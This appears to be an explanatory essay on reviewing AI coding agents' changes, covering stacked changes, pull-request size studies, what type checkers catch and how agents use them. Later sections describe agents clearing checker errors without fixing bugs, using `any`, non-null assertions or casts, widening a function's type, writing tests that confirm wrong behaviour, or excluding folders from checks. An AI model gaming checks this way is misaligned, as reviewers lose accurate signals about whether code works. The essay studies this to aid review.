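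Changes in a stack took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size, and went through about 1.5 times as many rounds of revision. But in the projects of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, stacked changes of fewer than ten lines merged faster than single ones, and in the telecommunications project ONAP there was practically no difference below 100 lines. Changes in the middle of a stack were the slowest to merge. At OpenStack, which makes software for cloud computing, the median was 362 hours for middle changes, 270 for the first and 324 for the last. A middle change has to wait for everything below it. In the comments, one reviewer withheld approval until somebody had verified the change underneath, and another told an author that a change couldn't merge because its parent had been abandoned.

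Belhouchette and colleagues compare one change in a stack with a single change of the same size, but a team has to choose between, for example, ten stacked changes of 100 lines and one change of 1,000. Their figures therefore don't quite answer the team's question. Much of the delay is also time spent waiting rather than reading, and stacked work may be harder. The study also didn't count bugs, so stacks could have taken longer because people reviewed them more carefully.

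They recommend concentrating review on the first change, because stacks whose first change drew a lot of discussion usually drew a lot on later changes too. The correlation is fairly strong (0.60), but difficult work would produce it however reviewers handled the first change. A simpler argument for the same advice is that a mistake in the first change can spoil all the others, so it is worth finding before anyone spends time on them.

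Changes that don't depend on one another have a different problem because the shared code changes while they wait. Kamalı and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which long-lived branches added nearly nine days to the time a change took to reach the main code. Forty open pull requests form 780 pairs, any of which might conflict. If two of them edit the same line, Git, the program that combines the branches, stops and somebody has to resolve the conflict. But suppose one renames `get_total` to `get_net_total` while another, still waiting, adds a call to `get_total`. They edit different lines, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict, and the added call fails even though each diff was correct when its reviewer read it.

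### Whether agents' changes are larger than people's

It is unclear how agents divide their work without instructions, and studies disagree even on whether their pull requests are larger than people's. Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with 567 written by people, and found that the Claude Code pull requests added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for people's. In a much larger sample, Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found almost no difference, with medians of 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that people's pull requests are larger, although the effect on lines is small.

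Agarwal and colleagues attribute such contradictions to which agents, repositories and thresholds each study includes, and the details of these two studies support this. Claude Code was the only agent in the first study but accounted for just 459 of 33,596 pull requests in the second, about 1%, while OpenAI's Codex accounted for 65%. The human pull requests also came from different sources. Watanabe and colleagues took theirs from the same authors and projects as the agent's, and Pham and Ghaleb took theirs from popular repositories. A typical human pull request added 24 lines and deleted 8 in the first study but changed 88 in the second. That difference is larger than the one between agents and people in either study, so the choice of human pull requests could determine the result.

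The data are also getting old, as Pham and Ghaleb's agent pull requests end in July 2025 and people have since given agents longer tasks. Brodzinski's figures from Lunar Logic suggest that pull requests grow when Claude writes the code, but they compare only two projects. Readers can learn little from a median about the occasional 2,000-line change, the kind that most needs splitting.

The studies agree better about commits. Pham and Ghaleb found a median of one commit in an agent's pull request and two in a person's, and the number of commits was also the largest difference between agents' and people's pull requests in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. Agents in those samples usually submitted their work as a single commit, so reviewers had no sequence of steps to follow. This looks like a missed opportunity, because Pham and Ghaleb also found that agents' descriptions matched the code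 better than people's for individual commits, but summarised whole pull requests slightly less well. Agents may therefore explain a series of small commits better than one large change.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger pull requests from AI agents were less likely to merge, whichever agent wrote them. Watanabe and colleagues attributed 3 of 92 rejections to the pull request's size. In one of these, the maintainer closed the pull request in favour of smaller ones that would be easier to review. But a lower merge rate isn't evidence that reviewers catch more of the bugs in large changes, because larger tasks also give an agent more chances to fail the tests or solve the wrong problem.

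### What practitioners argue

Several well-known programmers divide the work before the agent starts. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Armin Ronacher and Mitchell Hashimoto both give their agents tasks small enough to review, and Peter Steinberger plans tasks by their "blast radius", meaning how much of the code each could affect. One developer quoted there never asks the agent to build a whole feature at once, because smaller pieces are "easier to review, understand, and iterate on".

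Reviewing each task before the agent starts the next differs from splitting up a finished change. If the reviewer rejects the design in the first of eight tasks, the agent hasn't yet built the other seven on top of it. If the whole change is already finished, the reviewer may hesitate to throw away 2,000 working lines over a doubtful decision in the first fifty. But the agent has to stop after each task until a person has read it. A team that runs agents overnight either gives up much of the benefit of having them or lets them continue and ends up with a stack of unreviewed changes.

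Agarwal and colleagues collected complaints from blogs and forums about both the size and the number of AI-generated changes. One developer calls reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-written code after the fact "miserable". Another writer says that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a sprint (typically two weeks) is "skimming, not reading". Splitting the work into smaller changes would help the first developer but might well make things worse for the engineer with 200 pull requests.

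Sceptics go further and argue that 4,000 diffs of ten lines are no easier to judge than one diff of 40,000. Under the model of review time, the small diffs would take much longer. Reading 40,000 lines at 400 an hour takes 100 hours in either form, but starting 4,000 separate reviews at ten minutes each adds another 667 hours. The reviewer of the small diffs would also see almost none of the connections between the parts.

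People who favor small changes usually reply that they are easier to reject, postpone or undo individually, and that several people can share them out. This helps when the parts are independent, because if a release goes wrong, the team can remove one change and keep the rest. It helps less when a feature's parts only work together, because removing one breaks the others. Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. Even if loading context took no time, those 40,000 lines would still take 100 hours of reviewers' time, unless a program can check some of them first.

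## What a type checker catches before a person reads the change

A type checker can go through 40,000 lines in minutes, and it checks the last file as thoroughly as the first. In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Cassidy Williams describes type systems as a safety net for code that developers didn't write themselves. How much a type checker catches depends on the kind of mistake.

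### Changing seconds to a duration

Suppose a program has a function that waits before retrying a failed payment, and 60 places in the code call it. The function takes a number of seconds, but people keep passing milliseconds by mistake. The team asks an agent to replace the number with a `Duration`, a type for lengths of time that programmers can create only by naming a unit. The agent starts with the definition:

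```python
def pause(seconds: float) -> None:     # before
def pause(length: Duration) -> None:   # after
```

All 60 callers still pass a number. When the agent runs mypy, a type checker for Python, it prints a line like this for each of them:

```text
billing/retry.py:41: error: Argument 1 to "pause" has incompatible type "int"; expected "Duration"
```

The agent works through the list, changing `pause(30)` to `pause(Duration.seconds(30))`. If it stops after 57 callers, the next type checker run lists the other three. Searching the text for `pause(` is less reliable because, unlike the checker, it doesn't work out which function each name refers to. The search also finds unrelated calls, such as those that pause a video player, and misses calls in files that import the function under another name.

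The reviewer therefore doesn't have to look for callers the change missed. The 60 edited lines still need a quick look. The old parameter was in seconds, so each edited line should wrap the caller's old argument in `Duration.seconds()`. The reviewer only needs to think about lines that do something else.

Similarly, if the agent renames the field `invoice.total` to `invoice.net_total`, the checker reports every line that still uses the old name. This matters more in Python than in most languages, because a leftover `invoice.total = 0` doesn't crash. Python creates a new `total` field, and `net_total` keeps its old value.

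A checker can also find code that doesn't know about a new case. Suppose an order can be paid or shipped, and this code, from a function declared to return text, picks the message for the customer:

```python
match status:
    case Status.PAID:
        return "Thank you"
    case Status.SHIPPED:
        return "On its way"
```

If the agent adds a third status, `REFUNDED`, the function returns nothing for refunded orders, so mypy reports an error here even though nobody edited these lines. If the last case had been `case _`, which matches anything, mypy would accept the code and refunded customers would read that their order was on its way.

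Some programmers break the code on purpose so that the compiler will list the places they have to change. Ayende's *Leaning on the compiler* describes a method whose result used too much memory. He changed what the method returned, which broke every place that called it, then fixed them one by one, sometimes passing the change up to the next layer of code. He relies on tests to check whether the program works, and uses the compiler only to find the places he has to change.

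A type checker can list the callers affected by a change only if the change produces type-checking errors. If `get_timeout()` changes from returning seconds to returning milliseconds, the checker reports nothing because both are numbers. Renaming the function to `get_timeout_ms()` at the same time breaks every caller, so the checker lists them.

Google has used compiler-based tools for this sort of work on a far larger scale. Wright's *Incremental Type Migration Using Type Algebra* describes a method that starts from a small amount of type information added by hand and spreads new types through a large C++ codebase. The method generated more than 20,000 separate changes.

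### Mistakes that pass the check

The `Duration` type prevents confusion about units only after somebody has turned a number into a `Duration`. Suppose one of the 60 callers had a delay in milliseconds and converted it correctly:

```python
pause(delay_ms / 1000)               # before
pause(Duration.seconds(delay_ms))    # after
```

The agent dropped the division that converts milliseconds to seconds, so a half-second pause now lasts more than eight minutes. The type checker accepts the change because `Duration.seconds()` still takes a number and returns a `Duration`.

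Automatic conversions can cause similar trouble. The documentation of Abseil, Google's C++ library, gives an example in which code multiplies a duration by 3.5 but the result is only three times as long, because the 3.5 is inside a wrapper type that the library converts to a whole number. The code compiles, and the documentation warns that this kind of behaviour is hard to spot where the call is made.

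The next three edits pass because every value still has the type that the code expects.

| Edit | Result | Why the checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer(source, target)` becomes `transfer(target, source)` | Money moves in the wrong direction | Both arguments are account numbers |
| The default length of a pause goes from 30 seconds to 3 | Every caller that relies on the default retries sooner | Both defaults are durations |
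| `save(order)` and `send_receipt(order)` change places | Customers get receipts for orders that then fail to save | Each call is valid in either position |

The changed default is awkward to review because the diff contains one edited line, but the behaviour changes at every `pause()` call elsewhere in the program.

A type checker also can't check data that comes from outside the program. Suppose the length of a pause comes from a settings file that still contains `30`. The checker runs before the program opens the file, so it relies on the programmer's declaration of what the file will contain. The same is true of data from databases and other companies' services. TypeScript adds static types to JavaScript, but its compiler removes them before the program runs, so incoming data isn't checked against them unless somebody writes code to do it.

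Every type checker in common use also lets programmers turn off some of its checks, for example with `any` in TypeScript, a cast (an instruction to treat a value as having a certain type) or a comment telling the checker to ignore a line. In *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025), Nsofor and Greenman are studying how developers use Python's version of `any` in 221 GitHub projects that use mypy, and have found eight patterns. They point out that this type greatly weakens the type system but makes types easier to adopt.

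A new escape hatch is at least visible in the diff, and a simple script can flag it. Gaps that were already in the code are harder to see. By default, mypy skips the inside of any function that has no type annotations. If `pause` really had 74 callers and 14 of them were in such functions, the agent would repair the other 60, the checker would then report no errors, and the 14 would fail when they ran.

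### How many real bugs a checker would have caught

The examples don't show how common each kind of mistake is. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub. JavaScript has no static types of its own, but developers can add them with Microsoft's TypeScript or Facebook's Flow. For each bug, the researchers took the code from just before the fix, added types by hand around the faulty lines, and ran both checkers to see whether they reported the bug.

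An annotation counted only if it was consistent with what the correct program would have needed. Without this rule, a mistaken annotation, such as one declaring that a number is text, could have counted simply because it made the checker report an error.

Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). They caught mostly the same bugs, for a combined total of 63. Of the bugs that neither caught, 78% were errors in implementing the program's intended behavior. The next largest group was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, which a checker accepts because it is still text.

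*An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with mypy on 400 issues from 210 projects. Mypy caught 43 of them, or 11%. But many of the issues were requests for improvements, and of the 219 that were bugs, mypy caught 33, or 15%. This matches Gao and colleagues' result and is the fairer comparison, because they had also removed issues that weren't bugs. The exact match is partly luck, since a sample of 219 leaves a range of roughly 10% to 20%, and a quarter of the 400 issues came from one project, the server management tool Ansible.

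Mishandled missing values were the largest group of bugs that mypy caught. In one case, a program looked up a record in a database and passed the result to a function that expected a record. When the database had no match, the lookup returned `None` and the program crashed.

#### Why 15% understates what checkers stop

Both studies used public bugs, which had already entered the shared code. By then the author had usually run the program and its tests, and often somebody had reviewed the code. Type errors are easier to find by running the code than most bugs are, because they tend to crash the program as soon as the faulty line runs.

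Suppose, using invented numbers, that programmers write 100 bugs and a type checker could catch 40 of them. Testing removes 35 of those 40 and 32 of the other 60, which leaves 33 public bugs. The checker could catch 5 of those 33, or 15%, compared with 40% of the original 100. If the team used the checker, it would have 5 fewer public bugs and would find the other 35 that the checker can catch sooner than testing does.

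Review happens somewhere between these two points, so the share of bugs a type checker can catch in a change under review depends on how thoroughly the author tested it. We also can't infer from the 15% how many bugs reviewers had missed, because some of the projects were tiny and at least one had a single contributor, who may have had no reviewer.

The 15% figure could also be too high, because the researchers had the fix in front of them and knew which lines to annotate. They also assumed that a team had added types throughout its code and fixed every error the checker reported. A team that uses `any` whenever the checker complains would catch fewer bugs. Still, a 15% reduction would interest many teams. An engineering manager at Microsoft told Gao and colleagues that cutting the bugs entering the code by 10% or more would be an easy decision unless it, say, doubled development time.

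#### Comparing whole languages

Other studies compare bugs in projects written in different languages. Khan and colleagues summarise the best-known of these, in which Ray and colleagues studied 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages and found a significant relationship between code quality and strong, static typing. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, allowing for sparse data and for changes wrongly counted as bug fixes, the number of languages with significant results fell from 11 to 4.

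Even a flawless comparison of languages would leave the cause uncertain, because people choose languages for particular kinds of software, and a team that chooses a strict language may also test more. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by running the type checker on the same faulty program developers had written. But their method can't show whether a team that uses types has fewer bugs overall, because it might test less.

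### Stronger types and what they cost

Some of the mistakes that pass an ordinary check fail a stricter one. In Python, for example, a team can give customer numbers and order numbers separate types:

```python
CustomerId = NewType("CustomerId", int)
OrderId = NewType("OrderId", int)
```

Both are still whole numbers when the program runs, but the checker now rejects a call that swaps them. It can't catch the swapped accounts in `transfer(source, target)`, because both arguments have the same type. The team could create separate types for source and target accounts, but an account that sends money today may receive it tomorrow, so programmers would have to convert the accounts for every transfer and could swap them at that step.

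Non-null types separate values that are always present from values that may be missing, so the programmer has to handle the missing case before using the second kind. TypeScript added an option for this in version 2.0. When Gao and colleagues measured the difference on their 400 bugs, version 2.0 caught 60, including 22 that version 1.8 had missed.

Rust, a language often used in place of C and C++, goes further with ownership rules. Each value has one owner at a time. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects code that might use it after the program releases its memory, or that changes it while another part of the program is reading it. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that such errors, known as memory-safety bugs, have fallen below 20% of Android's security vulnerabilities for the first time.

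These rules would only partly help with the account that ended at −60 after two withdrawals arrived together. In ordinary Rust, two threads can't both change the balance unless something coordinates them, usually a lock that lets in one at a time. But a programmer could take the lock to check the balance, release it, and take it again to subtract the money. The compiler would accept that code even though it still has the bug.

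In the same article, Google reports that Rust changes to Android had a rollback rate four times lower than C and C++ changes and spent 25% less time in code review. This comes closest to showing that stricter types make a reviewer's work easier, but it has several possible explanations. C and C++ also have static types, so the figures don't compare typed with untyped code. Engineers choose which parts of Android to write in Rust, and those parts may be newer or simpler than the older C and C++ code. A shorter review could also mean that the reviewer had less to check or trusted the compiler to have checked the code.

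The most direct burden of types is writing them. Gao and colleagues needed an average of 2.4 extra tokens (words or symbols) to expose a bug in TypeScript and 1.7 in Flow. Khan and colleagues needed about six annotations per bug in Python. These counts apply when somebody already knows where the bug is, so they leave out the work of adding types to the rest of the program.

Types can also add work. Hanenberg and a colleague found in an earlier experiment that having to write casts slowed people down on trivial tasks but made no significant difference on longer ones. Stricter types also give reviewers more to check, because they add conversions such as the one now in each of the 60 calls to `pause`.

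### Whether types help people find the other mistakes

If a type checker removes the type errors and the types make the code easier to understand, reviewers may find more of the remaining semantic errors. *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on this question.

Thirty-three people, most of them students, completed nine tasks in Java, which has static types, and nine matching tasks in Groovy, a similar language that they used without types. The program had about 1,300 lines. The researchers made two versions with the same structure, a video game and an email program, so that people wouldn't recognise it the second time. They measured how long each person took to make the tests pass.

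Static typing made type errors much faster to fix. In one task, the code passed a player and a game level to a command in the wrong order. The median time to fix it was 116 seconds in Java and 750 in Groovy. Java's compiler pointed to the faulty line because a player and a level have different types, while the Groovy program failed later, in a different part of the code. If both arguments had been players, the Java group would have lost this advantage.

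Two other tasks contained semantic errors that didn't break any type rules. In one, the program created the wrong kind of job when the cursor reached the end of an email, so it went back to the top instead of opening the next message. In the other, the code that moved a player to a new square left out a call, so the player also stayed on the old square.

Hanenberg and colleagues found no benefit from types on these two tasks, but participants were faster in whichever language they used second, and this practice effect was large enough to hide a moderate effect of types. Practice should roughly cancel out in the averages for all participants, which favor Groovy (814 seconds against 1,111 for Java on the first task, and 429 against 507 on the second). But individual times varied so widely that the averages are weak evidence that types do harm. An earlier experiment by Steinberg and Hanenberg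 with 31 people also found that types sped up the repair of type errors but not of semantic errors.

Reviewers also face a harder problem than these participants, who knew from a failing test that something was wrong. A reviewer first has to suspect that a call is missing, and faster repairs with static types wouldn't show that types help reviewers do that.

There is better evidence that types help people understand code. In five further tasks, participants had to work out which classes to use in undocumented code, and they were faster with Java than with Groovy in four. But the researchers had removed hints about types from variable names, so the Groovy code may have been harder to follow than real untyped code, where a reviewer can guess from a name like `customer_email` that the variable holds text.

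Part of the benefit comes from running the checker rather than reading the types. Hanenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Prechelt and Tichy compared two versions of C. The types were written in the code in both, but only one version checked the arguments passed to functions. With checking, participants finished one of the two tasks significantly faster.

The benefit may disappear when people write new programs. It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012) describes an earlier study in which Hanenberg designed a language for the experiment and had 49 people each use it for about 27 hours. Static types made no difference to overall development time, and Hanenberg and colleagues later reported that people had finished one part of the work faster without them.

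No published experiment appears to have compared how many bugs reviewers find in typed and untyped versions of the same change. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026) comes closest. It tracked the eye movements of 22 people, mostly undergraduates, as they read TypeScript files with or without type annotations. In four of the files, participants had to find a bug. They read whole files rather than diffs and had no type checker.

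Participants picked the right line in 9 of 44 attempts with type annotations and 12 of 44 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. They didn't look at lines more often when those lines had annotations, though most said afterwards that annotations helped them understand code. The groups were also uneven. Seventeen people saw the longest file, at 594 lines, with annotations and only five saw it without, while the imbalance was reversed for another difficult file. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether annotations help, especially for experienced reviewers.

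In the longest file, the bug was that the code used a setting as though it were always there, when it could be missing. None of the 22 participants picked the right line, and only three described the cause correctly, all of whom had the annotated version. Strict null checking is designed to report this kind of mistake, whether or not anyone notices the annotation.

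## What is left for the reviewer once an agent's code passes the type checker

A coding agent can run a type checker and fix the errors it reports before a reviewer opens the pull request, so most of the mistakes left for the reviewer are usually ones the checker can't detect.

### The edit-and-check loop

The agent edits a file, runs the type checker, reads the errors and edits again until no errors remain or it gives up. PyCon DE's *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development* summarises a talk about doing this with Pyrefly, a fast type checker for Python. According to the summary, agents without such feedback often miss callers during a refactor or fail to handle values that may be missing.

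The summary lists three ways to connect the agent to the type checker. A skill is a text file that describes when and how to run the checker, and it works only if the agent follows it. A hook runs the checker automatically, for example after every edit. The third way is the Language Server Protocol, the standard through which code editors already receive errors while somebody types.

Clearing an error often requires a decision that the checker can't judge. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, show a function like this one, which a model wrote to find the largest number below `n` that divides it:

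```typescript
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
}
```

When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns nothing, so the compiler rejects it. A corrected version ends with `return 1`, which Mündler and colleagues consider right, but the compiler would also have accepted `return 0` or `return 500`. A reviewer reading the finished diff can't tell that the model added the last line to satisfy the compiler.

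### What 94%, 70% and 78% are percentages of

Mündler and colleagues had six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, write short TypeScript functions. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and the other 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. These figures exclude programs that compiled but did the wrong thing, so the 94% is not the share of AI-written bugs that a type checker catches, though people sometimes quote it that way.

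Mündler and colleagues built a tool that prevents type errors while a model is writing code. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the tool rules out any token that would make it impossible to complete the program with correct types. The model then picks another. This cut compilation errors by more than half, but when models wrote functions from a description, the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5%.

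For Gemma 2 27B, one of the better models, the tool got 26 more programs to compile, and 17 of them were correct. Those 17 raised the model's pass rates by 1.7 percentage points on one set of tasks and 1.5 on the other, so the model must have written roughly 1,050 programs. Its pass rates imply that about 315 were wrong without the tool. Only 35 of those failed to compile, 32 of them because of type errors. So type errors made up over 90% of this model's compilation errors but only about 10% of its wrong programs. By the same calculation, compilation errors of any kind made up 11% to 27% of the wrong programs from each of the six models.

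This fits what Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeTD* when they ran short Python programs by five models of about 7 billion parameters against tests. About 78% of the failures were logic errors, meaning that the program gave a wrong answer rather than crashing or timing out. The share ranged from 62.9% to 90.6%, depending on the model and the tasks. The researchers conclude that static analysis (checking code without running it) is "of little help".

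That conclusion is a bit too strong, because a type error can still cause a wrong answer. If a Python function doesn't return its result, the test receives `None` instead of a number and records a wrong answer, but a type checker can report the missing return. A checker also wouldn't normally catch some failures outside the 78%, such as a division by zero or a program that never finishes.

The 70% comes from Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They studied Python tasks that require libraries, where models often call functions or use options that don't exist. These library hallucinations appeared in 8.1% to 40% of the answers. According to the abstract, static tools detected 16% to 70% of all errors and 14% to 85% of library hallucinations. The 70% is for one checker, Pyright, on data science programs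 by Claude 3. Pyright also flagged 82% of GPT-4's wrong programs on another set of tasks, but more than half of the programs it flagged there were correct.

Type checkers can flag a wrong program without identifying what is wrong with it. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 600 hallucinations by hand, mypy or Pyright had flagged 56.7% of those in the data science tasks, but only 37.6% for the right reason. On the other two sets of tasks, the tools identified the cause in 4% and 10% of cases. The researchers estimate that even ideal static tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of the hallucinations, depending on the tasks. For example, the checkers missed a call that gave NumPy, a library for numerical work, a list of pairs where it needs a flat list, because the library's type information doesn't record the difference.

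| Figure | What it is a share of | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (Mündler and colleagues) | Compilation errors that were type errors | Short TypeScript functions by models |
| 16% to 70% (Miranda-Pena and colleagues) | Wrong programs that a static tool flagged | Python programs by models, using libraries |
| 48.5% to 77% (Miranda-Pena and colleagues) | Library hallucinations that static tools could catch at best | The same Python programs |
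| About 78% (Voronkova and colleagues) | Wrong programs that gave a wrong answer | Short Python functions by models |
| 15% (Gao and colleagues) | Public bugs that a checker would have reported | JavaScript by people |

All the models in the table are small or old by 2026 standards, and they wrote each program in one attempt. An agent that runs a type checker as it works makes both type errors and other mistakes at first, but nearly all the mistakes left in the code it submits should be of the other kinds.

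Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried a single round of repair, in which a second model, o3-mini, received the faulty program and the checker's output. With Pyright, the share of Claude 3's data science programs that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. Most of the programs that newly ran were therefore still wrong. The checker may not have caused even the small gain in correctness, because o3-mini reached the same 44.3% without it. In the TypeScript experiment, by contrast, 17 of Gemma's 26 rescued programs were correct. Those tasks were simpler, so the type error was more often the only mistake.

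### Why the detection rate can fall while fewer bugs escape

Suppose an agent makes 100 bad edits, of which a type checker can report 60. A reviewer finds 70% of those 60 and 30% of the other 40. These numbers are invented. The right-hand column assumes that the agent runs the checker and fixes all 60 correctly.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edits in the pull request | 100 | 40 |
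| Found, of those the checker can report | 42 of 60 | none left |
| Found, of the rest | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Detection rate | 54% | 30% |
| Escaped defects | 46 | 28 |

The reviewer is as good as before, but the detection rate falls from 54% to 30% because the checker has removed the easy bugs and the remaining ones are harder to find on average. A manager who counts review comments would see them drop from 54 to 12 and might conclude that reviewers had stopped paying attention, although 18 fewer bugs got through.

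The checker caught 60 bad edits but prevented only 18 escapes, since the reviewer would have found the other 42 anyway. It also saves the time that the reviewer and the agent would have spent on those 42. If the reviewer uses that time to look harder and finds 45% of the remaining bad edits, 22 escape instead of 28. If a clean check makes the reviewer careless and the rate drops to 15%, 34 escape, which is still fewer than the 46 that would escape without the checker. With these numbers, only 40 would escape even if the reviewer approved everything unread.

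That last result depends heavily on the assumption that the checker can report 60 of the 100 bad edits. If it can report only 15, the share that Gao and colleagues found among public bugs, then 64 bad edits escape without the checker and about 60 with it. A reviewer who becomes careless and finds only 15% of the edits the checker misses lets through 72, which is more than escape without the checker. The true share in an agent's first draft is probably above 15%, because the bugs Gao and colleagues studied had mostly survived some testing.

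### The Pyrefly experiment

Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026), from the Typing Summit at the Python conference PyCon US, describes two experiments in which Pyrefly's developers tested whether a type checker helps agents finish their work. They gave agents programming tasks with and without a checker and used tests to decide whether the agents succeeded.

The first used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects such as Django and Matplotlib, which have few type annotations. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 with the type checker Pyrefly. The second used tasks from inside Meta, where more of the code has types, and tested Claude Opus with an earlier checker called Pyre.

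With the type checker, the agents' success rate on the internal tasks rose from 79.6% to 83.9%, or about a fifth fewer failures, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026). The agents also took 21% fewer steps and generally finished faster, though the talk does not report monetary costs. On SWE-bench Verified, the checker made no meaningful difference.

The transcript doesn't give the number of internal tasks, so the gain is hard to judge. If there were 500 tasks on each side, treated as separate samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The Pyrefly team attributes the different results to how thoroughly the code was typed, which is plausible, but the model, checker and tasks also differed. The team lists repeating the experiment on well-typed open-source code as a way to test this explanation.

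Showing agents type errors did not help on SWE-bench Verified because errors in neighbouring code distracted them. They fixed imports, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures instead of the assigned problem. In a real pull request, each of these repairs would be an unrequested edit for the reviewer to read. A team can reduce these edits by showing the agent only type errors that its own changes introduced.

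Running the type checker after every edit worked best. When it ran only once, at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. Claude tended to fix whatever errors it was shown, including irrelevant ones. GPT Codex concentrated on the task and dealt with type errors only when the surrounding program forced it to. The Pyrefly team expects these differences to change with newer models.

### Silencing the checker

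An agent can clear an error without fixing the mistake. Suppose `customer` may be missing because the program didn't find one, and the compiler rejects the first of these lines:

```typescript
sendReceipt(customer.email);                // error: possibly undefined
sendReceipt(customer!.email);               // passes
sendReceipt((customer as any).email);       // passes
if (customer) sendReceipt(customer.email);  // passes
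```

The `!` in the second line is a non-null assertion, which tells the compiler to assume the value is there. The third line uses `any`. Neither changes what happens when the program runs, so it still crashes if there is no customer. The fourth line prevents the crash, but somebody who has paid may get no receipt, and nobody will know. The right fix may be to refuse the payment earlier, which is a product decision.

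Agents seem to use these escape hatches more than people. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for people's. Agents also used more non-null assertions and type assertions (TypeScript's name for casts).

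Pull requests varied a lot around these averages. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 6, so a minority of pull requests with many uses of `any` probably account for much of the gap. The counts are also per pull request rather than per line, so the gap would be wider if agents made larger changes. Among the agents, Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while Copilot removed it more often than it added it.

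Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over using sound types. Their counts are consistent with this but don't show how often an agent added `any` in response to an error. An agent could just as well have written `any` in its first draft, as people do when they don't know what shape some data will have.

They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of people's, and suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. But projects had rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of people's, which left about 12% of the agents' and 72% of people's undecided. Among those with a decision, projects accepted 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's. The agents' higher overall acceptance rate therefore seems to reflect how many human pull requests were still waiting, and it isn't evidence that reviewers overlook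 `any`.

Sometimes an escape hatch is the right response, because type checkers also flag correct code. In Miranda-Pena and colleagues' experiment, only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on one set of tasks were wrong. An agent that had to change all flagged code would rewrite correct code too, and a comment that turns off one false alarm is easier to review than a rewrite. So a reviewer should ask for a reason for each new escape hatch.

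### Changing the types to fit the code

A strict ban on `any` may push an agent toward changes that are harder to see. Take the `pause` function from the previous section, which accepts a `Duration` so that nobody can confuse seconds with milliseconds. An agent adds a call that passes a plain number, and the checker reports an error. Instead of correcting the call, the agent edits the function so that it also accepts plain numbers and treats them as seconds:

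```python
def pause(length: Duration) -> None:          # before
def pause(length: Duration | float) -> None:  # after
```

The new call to `pause` may wrongly be passing milliseconds, and the next programmer can make the same mistake at any other call. But the edit looks like a harmless convenience, the type checker reports no error, and a search for escape hatches finds nothing.

Tests can have the same weakness. An agent that has misread a rule can write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. In the discount example from the Fregnan experiment, it might write a test confirming that customers at level 2 get no discount. Automated checks compare new code against the type declarations and existing tests, so when the agent edits those, the reviewer has to check the edits too. A reviewer might sensibly start with changes to type declarations, existing tests and the checker's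 settings, where an agent can also clear errors by excluding a folder from the check.

TypeScript makes it easier to check an edit that is supposed to change only types. A script can compile the code before and after the edit and compare the resulting JavaScript, which contains no types. If the output is identical, the edit did not change the program's behaviour, though the new types may still be wrong.

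### Treating a clean check as proof

The `transfer` call that sends money in the wrong direction passes all type checks, and so does a program whose unannotated functions mypy skipped. None of the experiments above measured whether a clean check makes human reviewers less careful, so the carelessness of the reviewer in the invented example is a guess.

Agents may show a similar effect. The Pyrefly talk reports that a message showing zero errors helped keep agents on course, and that regular checks stopped them from re-verifying their work after every edit. This saves steps when the code is right, but it could also lead agents to stop looking for errors too early when the remaining mistake is one the checker can't report. The talk doesn't separate the two cases.

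The reviewer also has to look for code that works but is hard to follow. CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that people wrote alone. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted group, and inconsistent names nearly twice as common, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. A type checker wouldn't report most of these problems, whoever wrote the code. CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer, so it has an interest in finding them.

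### Types or tests

Those who favour typed languages for agents, like Cassidy Williams at GitHub, value type checking because it runs whether or not anyone has thought of the right test. The PyCon DE summary adds that a type checker can find deeper mistakes than a linter, which looks for bad style and simple mistakes, and is still fast enough to run after every edit. Tests are thorough but slower.

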